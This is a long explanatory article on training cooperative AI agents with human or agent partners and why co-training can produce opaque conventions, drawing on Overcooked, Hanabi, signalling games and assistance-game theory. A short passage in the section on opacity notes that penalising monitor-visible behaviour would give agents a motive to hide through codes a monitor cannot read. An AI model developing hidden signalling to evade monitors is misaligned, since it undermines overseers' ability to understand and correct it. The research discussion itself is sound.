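# Training AI agents together with human partners: why it is discouraged, and the risk of opaque coordination strategies

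## What is co-training, and who advises against it?

Co-training is a way of building an artificial agent that has to work with a partner, in which both learn at the same time and continually adapt to each other. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a chatbot or a program that controls a video game character or robot arm. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Agents usually acquire their policies through reinforcement learning, in which they act, receive a numerical reward, and shift their policies towards the actions that earned more.

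Anyone training an agent to cooperate with people must choose its training partner, which may be another program or a person. Many researchers avoid partners that learn alongside the agent because they worry that the two will develop a way of cooperating that works for them but that nobody else can follow.

Most experiments on the question use common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same reward. The players have no reason to cheat, but they can still misjudge each other. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate the danger with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and picks a branch where it expects 3 points, but its human opponent makes a mistake that raises the agent's score to 7. In the common-payoff game, the agent heads for the branch worth 8 points if both players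 choose well. The human chooses badly, and the team gets 1 point, the worst result available. A mistake by a partner hurts both players, especially if the agent did not plan for it.

Many common-payoff games also have more than one good solution. A convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if both partners follow it. *ConventionPlay* (2026), a paper on agents that must cope with unfamiliar partners, uses the example of driving on the right. Drivers who know the rule avoid collisions without knowing where other cars are going. Driving on the left would work as well if everyone did it. An opaque strategy is a convention that someone outside the training could not readily understand or predict.

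### Three ways to train a cooperative agent

Discussions of co-training often run together three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who is the partner in training? | Does the partner keep learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with agent | Another program, often a copy of the agent | Yes |
| Agent with a proxy human | A fixed model that plays the person's part | No |
| Live co-training | A real person | Yes |

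The most common form of training an agent with an agent is self-play, in which the agent practises with copies of itself. It needs no human data and runs entirely in simulation. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained an assistant jointly with a second program, then replaced that program with a person. Only the second program knew which fruit the pair should collect, lemons or plums. This was still co-training between agents, because the person joined only after the learning was over. Woodward and colleagues knew that the codes agents invent over a message channel are hard to interpret, so they provided no channel, and the agents could only move around a grid and watch. People scored significantly higher with the assistant than alone. Joint training can therefore produce behaviour that people can use, at least where the task leaves little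 room for a code.

A proxy human usually starts from behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on recorded human actions. The designer freezes the resulting model and trains the agent to find a best response, the policy that gets the most reward with that fixed partner. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train an assistant in the building game Minecraft. Its fixed human model combined planning with imitation of five people, who were recorded building houses over 18 episodes. Because the model never changes, it and the agent cannot invent a code together, but the agent can still learn to rely on quirks of the model that no person shares.

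In live co-training, the person changes their habits while the agent changes its policy. Any convention they develop is stored partly in that person's memory, which engineers cannot copy or inspect.

### Overcooked and Hanabi

Most of the evidence comes from two games. Overcooked is a video game about running a kitchen, and Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of it for two cooks on a small grid. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. A cook can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The layouts make this hard, because one kitchen is so cramped that the cooks collide, and in another neither cook can serve soup alone. In a typical failure, the person goes for a dish when the best plan would be to fetch an onion. The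 agent expects the person to follow the best plan, so it goes for a dish too, and the pot stays short of an onion.

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, who see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one ascending stack per colour. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and a discard recovers one. Playing a card that does not fit loses one of three lives. A team that loses all three scores nothing; otherwise it scores one point per card in its stacks, up to 25. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the game as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge*. They calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints, too few to spell out the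 colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs. Players therefore infer intentions from hints, and even beginners do this in their first game. Someone who hears that a card is red may conclude that it is playable, since a teammate would probably not have used a token on it otherwise.

### Where the warning comes from

In a phrase that later papers echo, Carroll and colleagues wrote that "agents that are allowed to co-train might converge onto opaque coordination strategies". In their example from Hanabi, agents that had trained together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the teammate's newest card was playable, whatever its colour, which no human would immediately understand. An agent that has learned such a code will keep using it with a human partner, who will not respond as the agent expects. Carroll and colleagues also found that agents trained only with other agents did worse with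 people than agents trained with a human model, though the gap was smaller with real people than in simulation.

The idea is slightly older than the phrase. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) treated a group's conventions as a choice among several stable solutions. An agent that learned in simulation before joining the group was likely to find a policy that scored well in training but failed with the group. In games of traffic, communication and team coordination, adding a small amount of imitation of the group's real behaviour made the agent much more likely to match the group's conventions.

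Both papers are about agents that train with other agents and meet people afterwards. It is unclear whether the warning also applies when a person takes part in the training, because that person learns the code too. "Red" works as a signal for "play your newest card" once both sides know it, so the strategy might be opaque only to third parties, such as a replacement, a supervisor or an inspector. The person's existing habits and language might also pull the pair towards conventions that other people share, or the person might just adjust to whatever the agent does.

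Few authors explicitly advise against training agents together with people. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Because people adapt to an agent while it adapts to them, Biswas and colleagues consider training two adaptive agents jointly. They reject this because such pairs often settle on a brittle convention that works only between the two. But the partners in that argument are still programs. About the unfamiliar partners the agent will eventually meet, including people, they write only that joint training "is not possible". Their own method trains the learners in levels. A set of partner models first learns to adapt to hand-designed policies, and the agent then learns to work with the partner models. Each level stays frozen while the next one trains, so two learners never change at the same time.

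*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) adds that rigid conventions "can pose safety risks" where people are unable to adapt appropriately. This concern, too, is about self-play, so the opacity argument against live co-training is mostly inferred from how programs behave with each other.

### A working norm with three grounds

The advice against co-training is an informal norm among researchers who build agents for cooperative games and assistance, and it shows mainly in how they train those agents. Laidlaw et al. and Biswas et al. keep the partner fixed while the final agent learns. Carroll et al. got the best results by starting their agent in self-play and then gradually switching it to a fixed human model.

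Other research communities do not share this view. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review that covers brain-computer interfaces, assistive devices and search-and-rescue teams, counts 69 of 77 studies as promoting co-learning and mutual adaptation. The review looked specifically for co-learning, so a high share is expected, but 69 studies is still a sizeable body of work based on the opposite assumption. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which samples more broadly, finds that the person and the system both adapt in only 7 of 50 works. Only the person adapts in 12, only the system in 8, and neither in 23.

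Three reasons for advising against co-training are often given together, but each has its own remedy. One is opacity, which means that an outsider may be unable to understand and predict what the pair does. This matters for supervision even if the pair performs very well.

An agent is overfitted to one partner if it works well with that partner but poorly with others, and this can happen even when its strategy is transparent. In the version of Overcooked that Biswas and colleagues use, the team must settle on one of three salads, and each cook contributes an ingredient. An agent that always chooses tomato and carrot is easy to understand but doesn't help a partner who is set on lettuce and onion. Biswas and colleagues distinguish such recipe choices from "signalling conventions", which are arbitrary protocols unrelated to the task. They formally define a signalling convention as one that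 is arbitrary and incompatible with every other solution, regardless of whether an observer could decode it. Their proof that layered training avoids such conventions is therefore more directly relevant to overfitting than to opacity.

Another objection is that reinforcement learning takes so much practice that live human feedback during training is "almost never practical", according to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025). This objection depends only on how much practice is needed, so a method that learned from a few dozen rounds would remove it, but not the other two.

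### Assistance games and the link to alignment

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Overcooked paper, has given three reasons why coordination between people and AI matters to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people want. Shah described them as rationalisations after the fact, and none of them is a reason to keep people out of training. The first is that assistance games require coordination. In an assistance game, the human and the assistant share a payoff, but only the human knows the goal, and the assistant must infer it. Shah considers such games extremely hard to solve whole, so it makes sense to study a part by giving the agent the goal and testing whether it can coordinate, as in Overcooked. The second is a general intuition, with no concrete story behind it, that an AI system should know how to work with an agent unlike itself. The third, which Shah guessed would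 matter most in practice, is that a convenient test environment draws more researchers to human-AI problems, so that they run into the difficulties sooner.

In a 2022 interview on the podcast TalkRL, Shah explained assistance using the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. The robot does not know which filling Alice wants, but every pie has the same crust, so it makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, and asks. Shah also distinguished what a system does from how its designers train it, and said assistance is mainly about what the system does. A designer can therefore accept the whole framework and still train the robot against a frozen model of Alice.

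Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the game its formal shape. At each time step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, the human takes an action $a^H_t$ and the assistant takes an action $a^R_t$. Both receive the reward $R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the goal and only the human observes it. If the human follows policy $\pi_H$ and the assistant $\pi_R$, the value of the pair is

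$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

the expected sum of rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Training against a proxy human means holding $\pi_H$ fixed and searching for the $\pi_R$ that makes $J$ largest. Co-training lets both policies move, and at its best it finds the pair with the highest $J$ of all.

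Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this optimal pair is the best the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned the goal. The definition does not specify which pair to choose when several tie for best, which is the kind of choice a convention settles. They leave this problem to future work.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a human and an assistant that learn together. In each round the human sees the goal and acts, and the assistant sees only the action and responds. Because they have no common language, each human action has to both earn reward and tell the assistant about the goal. They prove that suitable learning rules bring the pair's average reward, over many rounds, to at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would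 have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false. The proof assumes that the human seldom changes policy and that the assistant adapts quickly enough to keep up, and the pair learns faster if the two share a codebook from the start. It also assumes that the human follows an algorithm that plans both halves of the joint strategy in every round, which no real user will do. Since the guarantee covers only reward, a pair could meet it using a code that nobody else can read.

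## Why would joint training settle on a strategy that outsiders cannot read?

The argument is easiest to follow in a game small enough to work out by hand. A person wants tea, coffee or juice, each with equal probability. An assistant does not know which drink the person wants. The person can press one of three buttons, marked with a circle, a square and a triangle. The assistant sees which button the person pressed, then fetches a drink. Both receive a reward of 1 if it is the drink the person wanted, and 0 otherwise.

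The philosopher David Lewis introduced games of this kind in 1969 to study how signals could acquire meanings without anyone agreeing on them beforehand. The drinks game is also a very small assistance game.

### Six codes with the same reward

A perfect code gives each drink its own symbol. Three symbols are available for tea, two remain for coffee and one for juice, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 perfect codes. A pair that shares any one of them scores 1 in every round. The table shows what happens when a person who learned the first code is paired with six assistants, each of which learned a different perfect code.

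| Circle means | Square means | Triangle means | Score with a person who uses the first code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Coffee | Juice | 1 |
| Tea | Juice | Coffee | 1/3 |
| Coffee | Tea | Juice | 1/3 |
| Juice | Coffee | Tea | 1/3 |
| Coffee | Juice | Tea | 0 |
| Juice | Tea | Coffee | 0 |

If all six codes are equally likely, the average score is 1/3, the same as for an assistant that ignored the buttons and always fetched tea. So the training that took the original pair to a perfect score gives no benefit, on average, with a partner from another run. With two of the six codes, the assistant does worse than if it had ignored the buttons, because it brings the wrong drink every time.

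Studying the reward more closely does not help. Let $\varphi$ be a relabelling of the symbols, such as swapping the circle and the square. If both players relabel, the value $J$ of the pair stays the same:

$$J(\varphi(\pi_H), \varphi(\pi_R)) = J(\pi_H, \pi_R).$$

If only one partner relabels, their expected reward usually falls. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, state this property for common-payoff games in general and trace the coordination problem to it. Partners who train together can settle on the same one of several equally good strategies, but nothing makes separately trained partners choose the same one. The reward doesn't depend on what a stranger would guess, so a code in which the circle means tea because a cup is round earns the same as the other five codes.

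Sometimes the reward even leads learners away from a solution that strangers could find. In a second game from the same paper, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Partners who train together settle on one of the nine. Two strangers who do this match about one time in nine and average 0.11, but they would score 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever. Training for the highest joint score never leads to that choice. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) has a more severe case, in which either of two matching choices is worth 2 and a third, distinct choice is worth 1. Partners from separate optimal runs average 0 together. A later section covers training methods that remove such arbitrary choices.

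### How an accident becomes a rule

In simple learners, luck in the early rounds selects one of the six codes. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, simulated the game with three goals and three signals, using urns of balls as learners. In the drinks example, the person has one urn per drink, each starting with one ball for each symbol. The assistant has one urn per symbol, each starting with one ball for each drink. In every round, each player draws a ball from the relevant urn and acts on it. Both then return their balls, and if the drink was right, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from.

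At first the pair succeeds one time in three. Suppose the first success comes when the person wants tea and draws "circle", and the assistant then happens to draw "tea". Both of the urns they used now hold four balls, two of them alike. The next time the person wants tea, the chance of success is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \tfrac{5}{12}.$$

The first term is the chance of success with the circle, and the second is the chance of success with either of the other two symbols. Together they raise the chance of success for tea from 0.33 to 0.42. For coffee, the chance has fallen to 11/36, or 0.31, because the circle is now less likely to bring coffee. The circle therefore succeeds more often for tea, each success adds more balls, and the other drinks do better with the remaining symbols. One lucky draw does not fix the meaning of the circle,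 but a few can. In one of Barrett's runs, after a million rounds, the urn for the first goal held 333,688 balls for one signal and five for the other two combined.

Another run with identical starting urns may end in a different code. Barrett notes that every pairing of signals with goals occurs, and Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) proved in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that learners of this type have a positive probability of ending in any of the perfect codes. The six perfect codes must be equally probable because the starting urns don't favour any symbol. About 10 per cent of Barrett's runs got stuck at a success rate of two thirds, with two signals for one goal and one signal for the other two, so each perfect code has a probability of about 15 per cent.

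Modern agents learn with neural networks, which are far more capable than urns. Better learning makes a perfect code more likely but doesn't affect which code the agents reach. When Barrett's learners also removed a ball after each failure, the share of successful runs rose from 78 to 99 per cent in a game with four goals, and the symmetry between the codes remained. More goals make it harder for strangers to coordinate. With ten goals and ten signals there are 3,628,800 perfect codes, and partners from two different runs will agree on one signal in ten on average.

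### Why cooperation is where it hurts

Programs trained only by self-play and similar methods have beaten human experts at Go, even though they never played a human in training. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this unfamiliarity with people did not ruin them because the games are competitive. The two small games in their paper, drawn as payoff trees, show why competition matters.

In the competitive tree, the agent expected 3 and got 7. It had planned to maximise its worst-case score, $\max_a \min_h u(a,h)$, where $u$ is the agent's score, $a$ its move and $h$ the human's. The agent was therefore guaranteed at least 3, and a human mistake could only raise its score.

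In the common-payoff tree, the agent expected a score of 8 and got 1. It had aimed for the best outcome it and its partner could reach, $\max_a \max_h u(a,h)$, so any reply other than the one it expected could only lower the score.

The co-trained assistant in the drinks game has a similar ceiling. It expects a score of 1, and with a new partner it can only score lower. An assistant that picked drinks at random would average 1/3 with any partner, even one who pressed buttons to mislead it.

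The human makes a mistake in Carroll and colleagues' tree, but in the drinks game the newcomer and the assistant can each use a perfect code and still score 0 together. Practice at the game in general will not fix that, because neither of them is playing badly.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the success of mixed teams of people and AI in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag may come from the agents' individual skill, with little contribution from coordination. These results therefore may not be evidence against the problem described above.

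### When the co-trained partner is a person

Now suppose a real person, Ana, presses the buttons while the assistant learns. After some practice, they settle on circle for coffee, square for juice and triangle for tea. The code is clear to Ana, who could write it on a card.

Ben takes over from Ana and has no card. If he brings a code from another machine, he can expect to score 1/3 on average, as in the table above. A supervisor sees the button and the drink but not the wish, so when the circle lights up and coffee arrives, she cannot tell from the log whether the coffee was correct. The designer can see from the assistant's policy that the circle leads to coffee, but whether coffee is the right response depends on the other half of the code, which only Ana knows.

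In a game this small, an observer who knows what Ana wants needs only two rounds with different drinks to learn the whole code, since the third symbol follows by elimination. The problem becomes serious when there are many goals, or when the agent responds to a long history of actions instead of one button press.

People do settle on arbitrary codes in this way. In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues had students play Lewis's game for money in groups of six senders and six receivers, with anonymous partners reassigned at random every round. The researchers used symbols with no obvious connection to each other, such as @ and #, and shuffled the options on the screen. With two states and two signals, most players were following a common code by the thirtieth round. With three of each, three of ten groups reached a reliable code within 60 rounds, and the others were still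 improving. Different groups attached different signals to the same states.

Sixty rounds is quick compared with a simulation of the same set-up by Bruner and colleagues, in which urn-type learners took about 44,000 rounds on average to reach 95 per cent success with three states. Cochran and Barrett (2021), in *How signaling conventions are established*, conclude that people tend to keep a choice that has just worked and to switch after failures, with some inertia. This rule is faster than urn learning, but it also favours no particular code. In sessions with spare signals, individual senders developed their own vocabularies. Receivers had to learn them all, and sometimes seemed to forget a meaning several rounds after getting it right.

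All of these players were human, so extending the results to a person and a learning assistant is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for neutral signals, because they earn the same reward no matter who plays.

People seem to know when a code is private. *From partners to populations* (2021) discusses experiments in which a speaker repeatedly described the same set of pictures to one listener, and the descriptions got much shorter. When a newcomer replaced the listener after six rounds, speakers went back to longer descriptions and then shortened them again. Ben can't fall back on a longer description because he has only three buttons. An assistant whose policy is fixed after training will keep using Ana's code unless its designer gave it a way to detect a new partner and adapt.

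### Opaque, unpredictable, partner-specific, hidden

Writers on this subject often use these words interchangeably. Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, treat opacity as the distance in meaning between an expression and what it refers to. An expression is transparent if anyone with the ordinary vocabulary can tell what it refers to. By that standard, all six codes in the drinks game are opaque, since a triangle, for example, has nothing to do with tea.

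Being able to predict a strategy is different from understanding it. A supervisor who has seen the circle followed by coffee two hundred times can confidently predict the next drink without knowing what the button is for. An assistant that flips a coin between tea and coffee when asked for "something hot" is easy to understand but hard to predict.

A code is partner-specific if it works only within the pair or group that made it. Such codes can be quite readable. Boyce and colleagues took conversations from games in which groups had invented nicknames for twelve abstract shapes, and asked strangers to identify the shape being described. In the first of these tests, the strangers were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 8.3 per cent expected from guessing. The names differed from group to group, but people had based them on ordinary words and resemblances. Strangers did worse on descriptions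 that were very different from those of other groups.

In a common-payoff game, players get no reward for confusing a third party, so an unreadable code is a by-product of the tie between equally rewarded codes and doesn't show that the pair has something to conceal. If the designers penalised behaviour that a monitor could spot, the pair would have a motive to hide, because a code the monitor could not read would get a higher reward. Deliberate hiding can still fail. Boyce and colleagues cite earlier work in which pairs deliberately disguised their meaning and overhearers could often still work it out.

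### The designer writes half of the solution

The value $J(\pi_H, \pi_R)$ of an assistance game depends on both the human's policy and the robot's, so its solution is a pair of policies, but the designer supplies only $\pi_R$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method for finding the best pair works as if a coordinator handed each player a policy, and they acknowledge that programming both actors is "clearly infeasible in reality".

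One of their examples shows how much the human's half can contain, even without arbitrary symbols. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The goal $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is the value of a paperclip, and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. A person acting alone would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5. In the best joint solution, the person does so whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. At $\theta = 0.49$ this loses 0.02 in immediate value, but it leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. An observer who took this sensible choice at face value would wrongly conclude that the person values the two items exactly equally.

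Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask how two independent actors could arrive at policies that fit each other. Their 63 per cent guarantee is the best theoretical reason to think that a human and an assistant could learn together efficiently, and how they reach it matters for opacity.

In this setup, the assistant keeps a separate learner for each action the human can take and updates it from the reward alone, so it needs to know very little about the game. The human knows the goal in each round and can calculate what reward every combination of actions would have earned. The human feeds past goals into a planner that chooses policies for both players, then follows the human's policy. The assistant has to discover its own policy by trial and error and must relearn whenever the plan changes, so the planner must change plans rarely. The pair's total shortfall in reward is at most the planner's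 own shortfall, plus the reward lost while the assistant catches up, which grows with the number of changes, plus a small allowance for the chance that the planner changes plans more often than intended.

In the drinks game, Ana picks a code and sticks to it while the assistant follows. Because one side leads, the six-way tie is no longer an obstacle for the pair, though it still is for Ben.

Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall below the 63 per cent mark grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, and halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. If the human and the assistant agree on a codebook beforehand, the average shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/2}$, and halving it takes four times as many rounds. The codebook translates strings of human actions into policies for the assistant. To change the plan, the human performs a random string as an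 alert, then a string that spells out the new policy. To anyone without the codebook, this would look like pointless button-pressing.

The paper also proves two limits. Efficient methods cannot guarantee more than 63 per cent of the best possible score because, under a fixed policy, each signal can trigger only one response. When signals are scarce, the pair needs a small set of responses that together serve as many goals as possible, and finding the best set is computationally hard. This is a worst case, and a perfect code for three drinks is easy to find. The guarantees also require the sequence of goals to be fixed before play begins. If an adversary instead chose each goal after studying the pair's earlier rounds, and Ana had three drinks to ask for but only two buttons, the best code in hindsight would serve at least two thirds of the requests, while the learners could expect to serve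 no more than half. People's wishes do depend on what the assistant has just done, but seldom in the most damaging way possible.

Real people are also unlikely to behave like the planner. Cochran and Barrett's players worked by trial and error, and one sender sometimes abandoned a signal right after it succeeded. So the theorem is a poor guide to how quickly Ana and her assistant would get there.

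### When the argument fails

This argument holds only if several codes tie for best. Suppose half of the requests are for tea, 30 per cent for coffee and 20 per cent for juice, and that pressing the circle carries no penalty, the square a penalty of 0.1 and the triangle 0.2. The best code is then circle for tea, square for coffee and triangle for juice, because it uses the symbols with lower penalties for the more common drinks. Any two runs that find this code will agree, but runs may not find it. In Barrett's simulations, 92 per cent of runs reached a perfect code when three goals were equally likely, but only 12 per cent did when one of them came up 60 per cent of the time. Agreement between runs also doesn't make a code readable, since a newcomer who did not know the penalties would not see why the square means coffee.

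Actions that earn reward themselves can also break the tie between codes. In the paperclip game, a pair could in principle use a reversed code, in which making paperclips is a request for staples. Someone who values only staples would then get 90 points instead of the 92 they would get with the natural code, a difference small enough that an imprecise learner might miss it.

Free communication removes the problem more directly. If Ana and Ben share a language, she can tell him the code in one sentence, or the designer can print labels on the buttons. Either way, someone must be able to state the code, which is easy for a list of three symbols and much harder for a policy spread across the weights of a neural network.

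The third exception is a signal with a natural meaning. The economist Thomas Schelling called a choice that stands out to everyone a focal point, and Cochran and Barrett give the example of the word "hiccup", which sounds like the thing it names. If the buttons showed a teacup, a coffee bean and an orange, most people would use them the same way without practice. Experimenters try to prevent this effect. Cochran and Barrett used symbols that were mirror images of each other or symmetrical themselves, and Hu and colleagues define their coordination problem so that the players share no meaningful labels. People can also coordinate using signals with no established meaning if they share a situation. In *Instantaneous Conventions*, Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016) found that participants invented conventions using the most minimal signals possible, and changed them from one trial to the next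 as the constraints of the task changed.

A signal's natural meaning affects training only if one of the learners knows it. Two copies of an untrained program have no reason to connect a picture of a teacup with tea, and could just as well end up using it for juice. Ana would press the teacup for tea from the first round. Her urns would start out heavily weighted towards one code, so early luck would matter much less. The original warning was about pairs of programs, and it applies fully to live co-training only where the signals are as neutral as circles and squares. Many signals that an assistant and a person might come to use, such as a pause, a detour or the order of two chores, are somewhere in between, because they suggest something to most people but not always the same thing.

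## How do jointly trained agents fare with partners they have never met?

Researchers can test for private codes without deciphering them, by swapping partners. They run one training method several times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events of a run, and compare two scores. The self-play score is what an agent earns with the partner it trained with. The cross-play score is what it earns with partners from other runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define averages over $S$ runs of a two-player game that come to

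$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} J(\pi_i^1, \pi_i^2), \qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2),$$

where $\pi_i^1$ and $\pi_i^2$ are the first and second players from run $i$, and $J$ is again the expected reward of a pair. In the drinks game, self-play is 1, cross-play averages 1/3, and the gap is 2/3. A high score with only a small gap is a sign of zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a new partner at the first meeting, without practice together.

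### Red, yellow and the newest card

The Hanabi code that Carroll and colleagues made famous comes from *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018). The agents played two-player Hanabi and kept a shared estimate of the hidden cards, which they updated after every move by working out which hands would have led the partner to make that move. They averaged 24.17 points out of 25 and got a perfect score in 58.6 per cent of their games.

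When one agent hinted "red" or "yellow", the other played its newest card on the next move in over 80 per cent of cases. Players usually know least about that card, so a single hint that it is safe to play is very valuable. Foerster and colleagues estimate that the agents got about 40 per cent of their information from conventions, and the rest from the literal content of hints and from counting cards. All the strongest agents they examined used two colours to mean "play your newest card". The choice of colours is arbitrary because the rules treat all five alike, but the signal is useful whichever two are used.

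David Wu, who wrote a strong rule-based Hanabi program called FireFlower, studied some of the games together with the agents' card estimates and found most of this code readable. He noticed, for example, that the choice between "red", "yellow" and a direct hint often carried a second message about other cards. He did not decipher some signals for discarding older cards, and a few hints seemed weird to him. But he pointed out that the code could have changed with every turn in a cycle of three, and he found it for the most part "pretty understandable". Foerster and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that the best-known example of an opaque strategy is hard to understand mainly for a partner who meets it in play, and much less so for an expert with records and time to study them.

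Bard and colleagues tested how agents with different codes play together. They trained 50 agents independently for the two-player game, kept the ten best, and added the best agent of a second design called Rainbow. Each pairing played 1,000 games. The agents scored 20 or more with copies of themselves, but their scores fell sharply with the others, and some scored essentially zero with every unfamiliar partner. Teams of four did no better. The agents' codes conflicted. One agent used colour hints to mark the teammate's fourth card as safe to discard, while another used the different colours to show which card to play.

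The scoring rule exaggerates the fall, because teams lose lives when they misread hints, and a team that runs out of lives scores nothing. Joint training doesn't always produce a different code in each run. Separate Rainbow runs ended in nearly the same strategy, in which a rank hint typically meant that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect that this is partly because Rainbow agents remembered only the last action, which left them few possible codes.

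Hu and colleagues measured the gap with a stronger method. Their 12 self-play agents, which differed in seed and network design, averaged 23.97 with their own partners and 2.52 with each other's. When the agents also had to predict whether their cards were playable, they averaged 24.09 with their own partners and 17.65 with each other's. The extra task closed most of the gap, even though partners still learned together, because it encouraged them to rely on what the hints literally said.

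Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club, who each played one game with each of two bots. One was a self-play bot that averaged 23.99 with itself and 20.99 in cross-play, where its partners were bots that differed from it only in their random seed. With people it averaged 9.15, and the team lost all its lives in 85 per cent of games. The other bot had trained with randomly relabelled colours, which makes it hard for bots to develop a code based on particular colours. It averaged 15.75 with people, and the team lost all its lives in 45 per cent of games. Teams kept their points after losing all their lives, so these scores are not comparable with those of Bard and colleagues. The first bot's results show that a good cross-play score doesn't guarantee a good score with people, because runs of the same method can share habits that people do not have.

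Language models seem to behave differently. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) added one copy of Grok 3 Mini to teams of o4-mini playing Hanabi. Teams made up only of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams made up only of o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between the two. This is preliminary evidence from a single pairing of models. A likely explanation is that both models learned from human writing and did not develop their Hanabi play by practising with a fixed partner.

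### Overcooked with a model of a person

The Hanabi studies compare agents or bots with one another. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues used five Overcooked kitchens to ask more directly whether an agent should train with itself or with a model of a person. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill pots and the other to deliver. In Coordination Ring, both must travel around a loop between opposite corners. In Forced Coordination, neither can make and serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the cooks do better by passing onions across a counter than by carrying them around it.

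Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of online workers playing together. They dropped games that were incomplete or in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 time steps long. They split each kitchen's games at random into two halves and used behaviour cloning to train one model on each half. The first model served as a training partner. The second was the proxy human for testing, and only agents in a control condition trained with it.

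The study compared three main kinds of agent. The first trained by self-play. The second trained in a population of three agents that practised with each other, and a modified copy of the best agent regularly replaced the worst. The third, the human-aware agent, trained with the first cloned model, which simply imitated people. Each agent then played episodes of 400 time steps with the proxy human. The self-play and population agents had excellent scores with their own kind, but with the proxy human they struggled to match even the first cloned model. The human-aware agent did much better with the proxy human.

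A low score with the proxy human could just mean that the proxy human was a bad cook. To check this, Carroll and colleagues trained further agents with the proxy human itself and called their score the "gold standard", an estimate of what a well-prepared agent could achieve with that partner. This score was lower than what self-play agents achieved with themselves, so the partner's weakness explains part of the drop. It doesn't explain all of it, because self-play agents paired with the proxy human scored far below the gold standard. The comparison cannot show whether they failed because of a private code, a rigid habit or an unfamiliar situation.

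A planning program that had not trained with any partner had similar trouble. In two of the kitchens, it calculated a near-optimal plan for both cooks, took the first step, observed its partner's move and planned again. It scored well when paired with itself but far below the gold standard when paired with the proxy human. Much of the drop seemed to come from its assumption that its partner would move with perfect efficiency, when people are much slower. Wrong assumptions about a partner's skill can therefore cause the kind of poor coordination that critics attribute to co-training.

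The self-play agents' failures reported by Carroll and colleagues look more like inflexibility than secret signalling, and an onlooker could describe them after watching for a minute. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only the top pot and waited there for a soup while the human filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they expected players to move in a particular direction for each part of the task, and kept colliding with the human until the human gave way.

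The human-aware agent had also spent time in self-play. Agents that trained with a competent cloned model from the start tended to let the model do the cooking and never learned to cook well. In four of the five kitchens, Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play and gradually moved the agent to the cloned model. In Cramped Room, the move started after 500,000 time steps and finished at 3 million. This was unnecessary in Forced Coordination, where an idle agent earns nothing. The experiment thus compares self-play throughout with self-play followed by training with a fixed human model, so it gives no reason to avoid joint training early on.

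### Sixty real people

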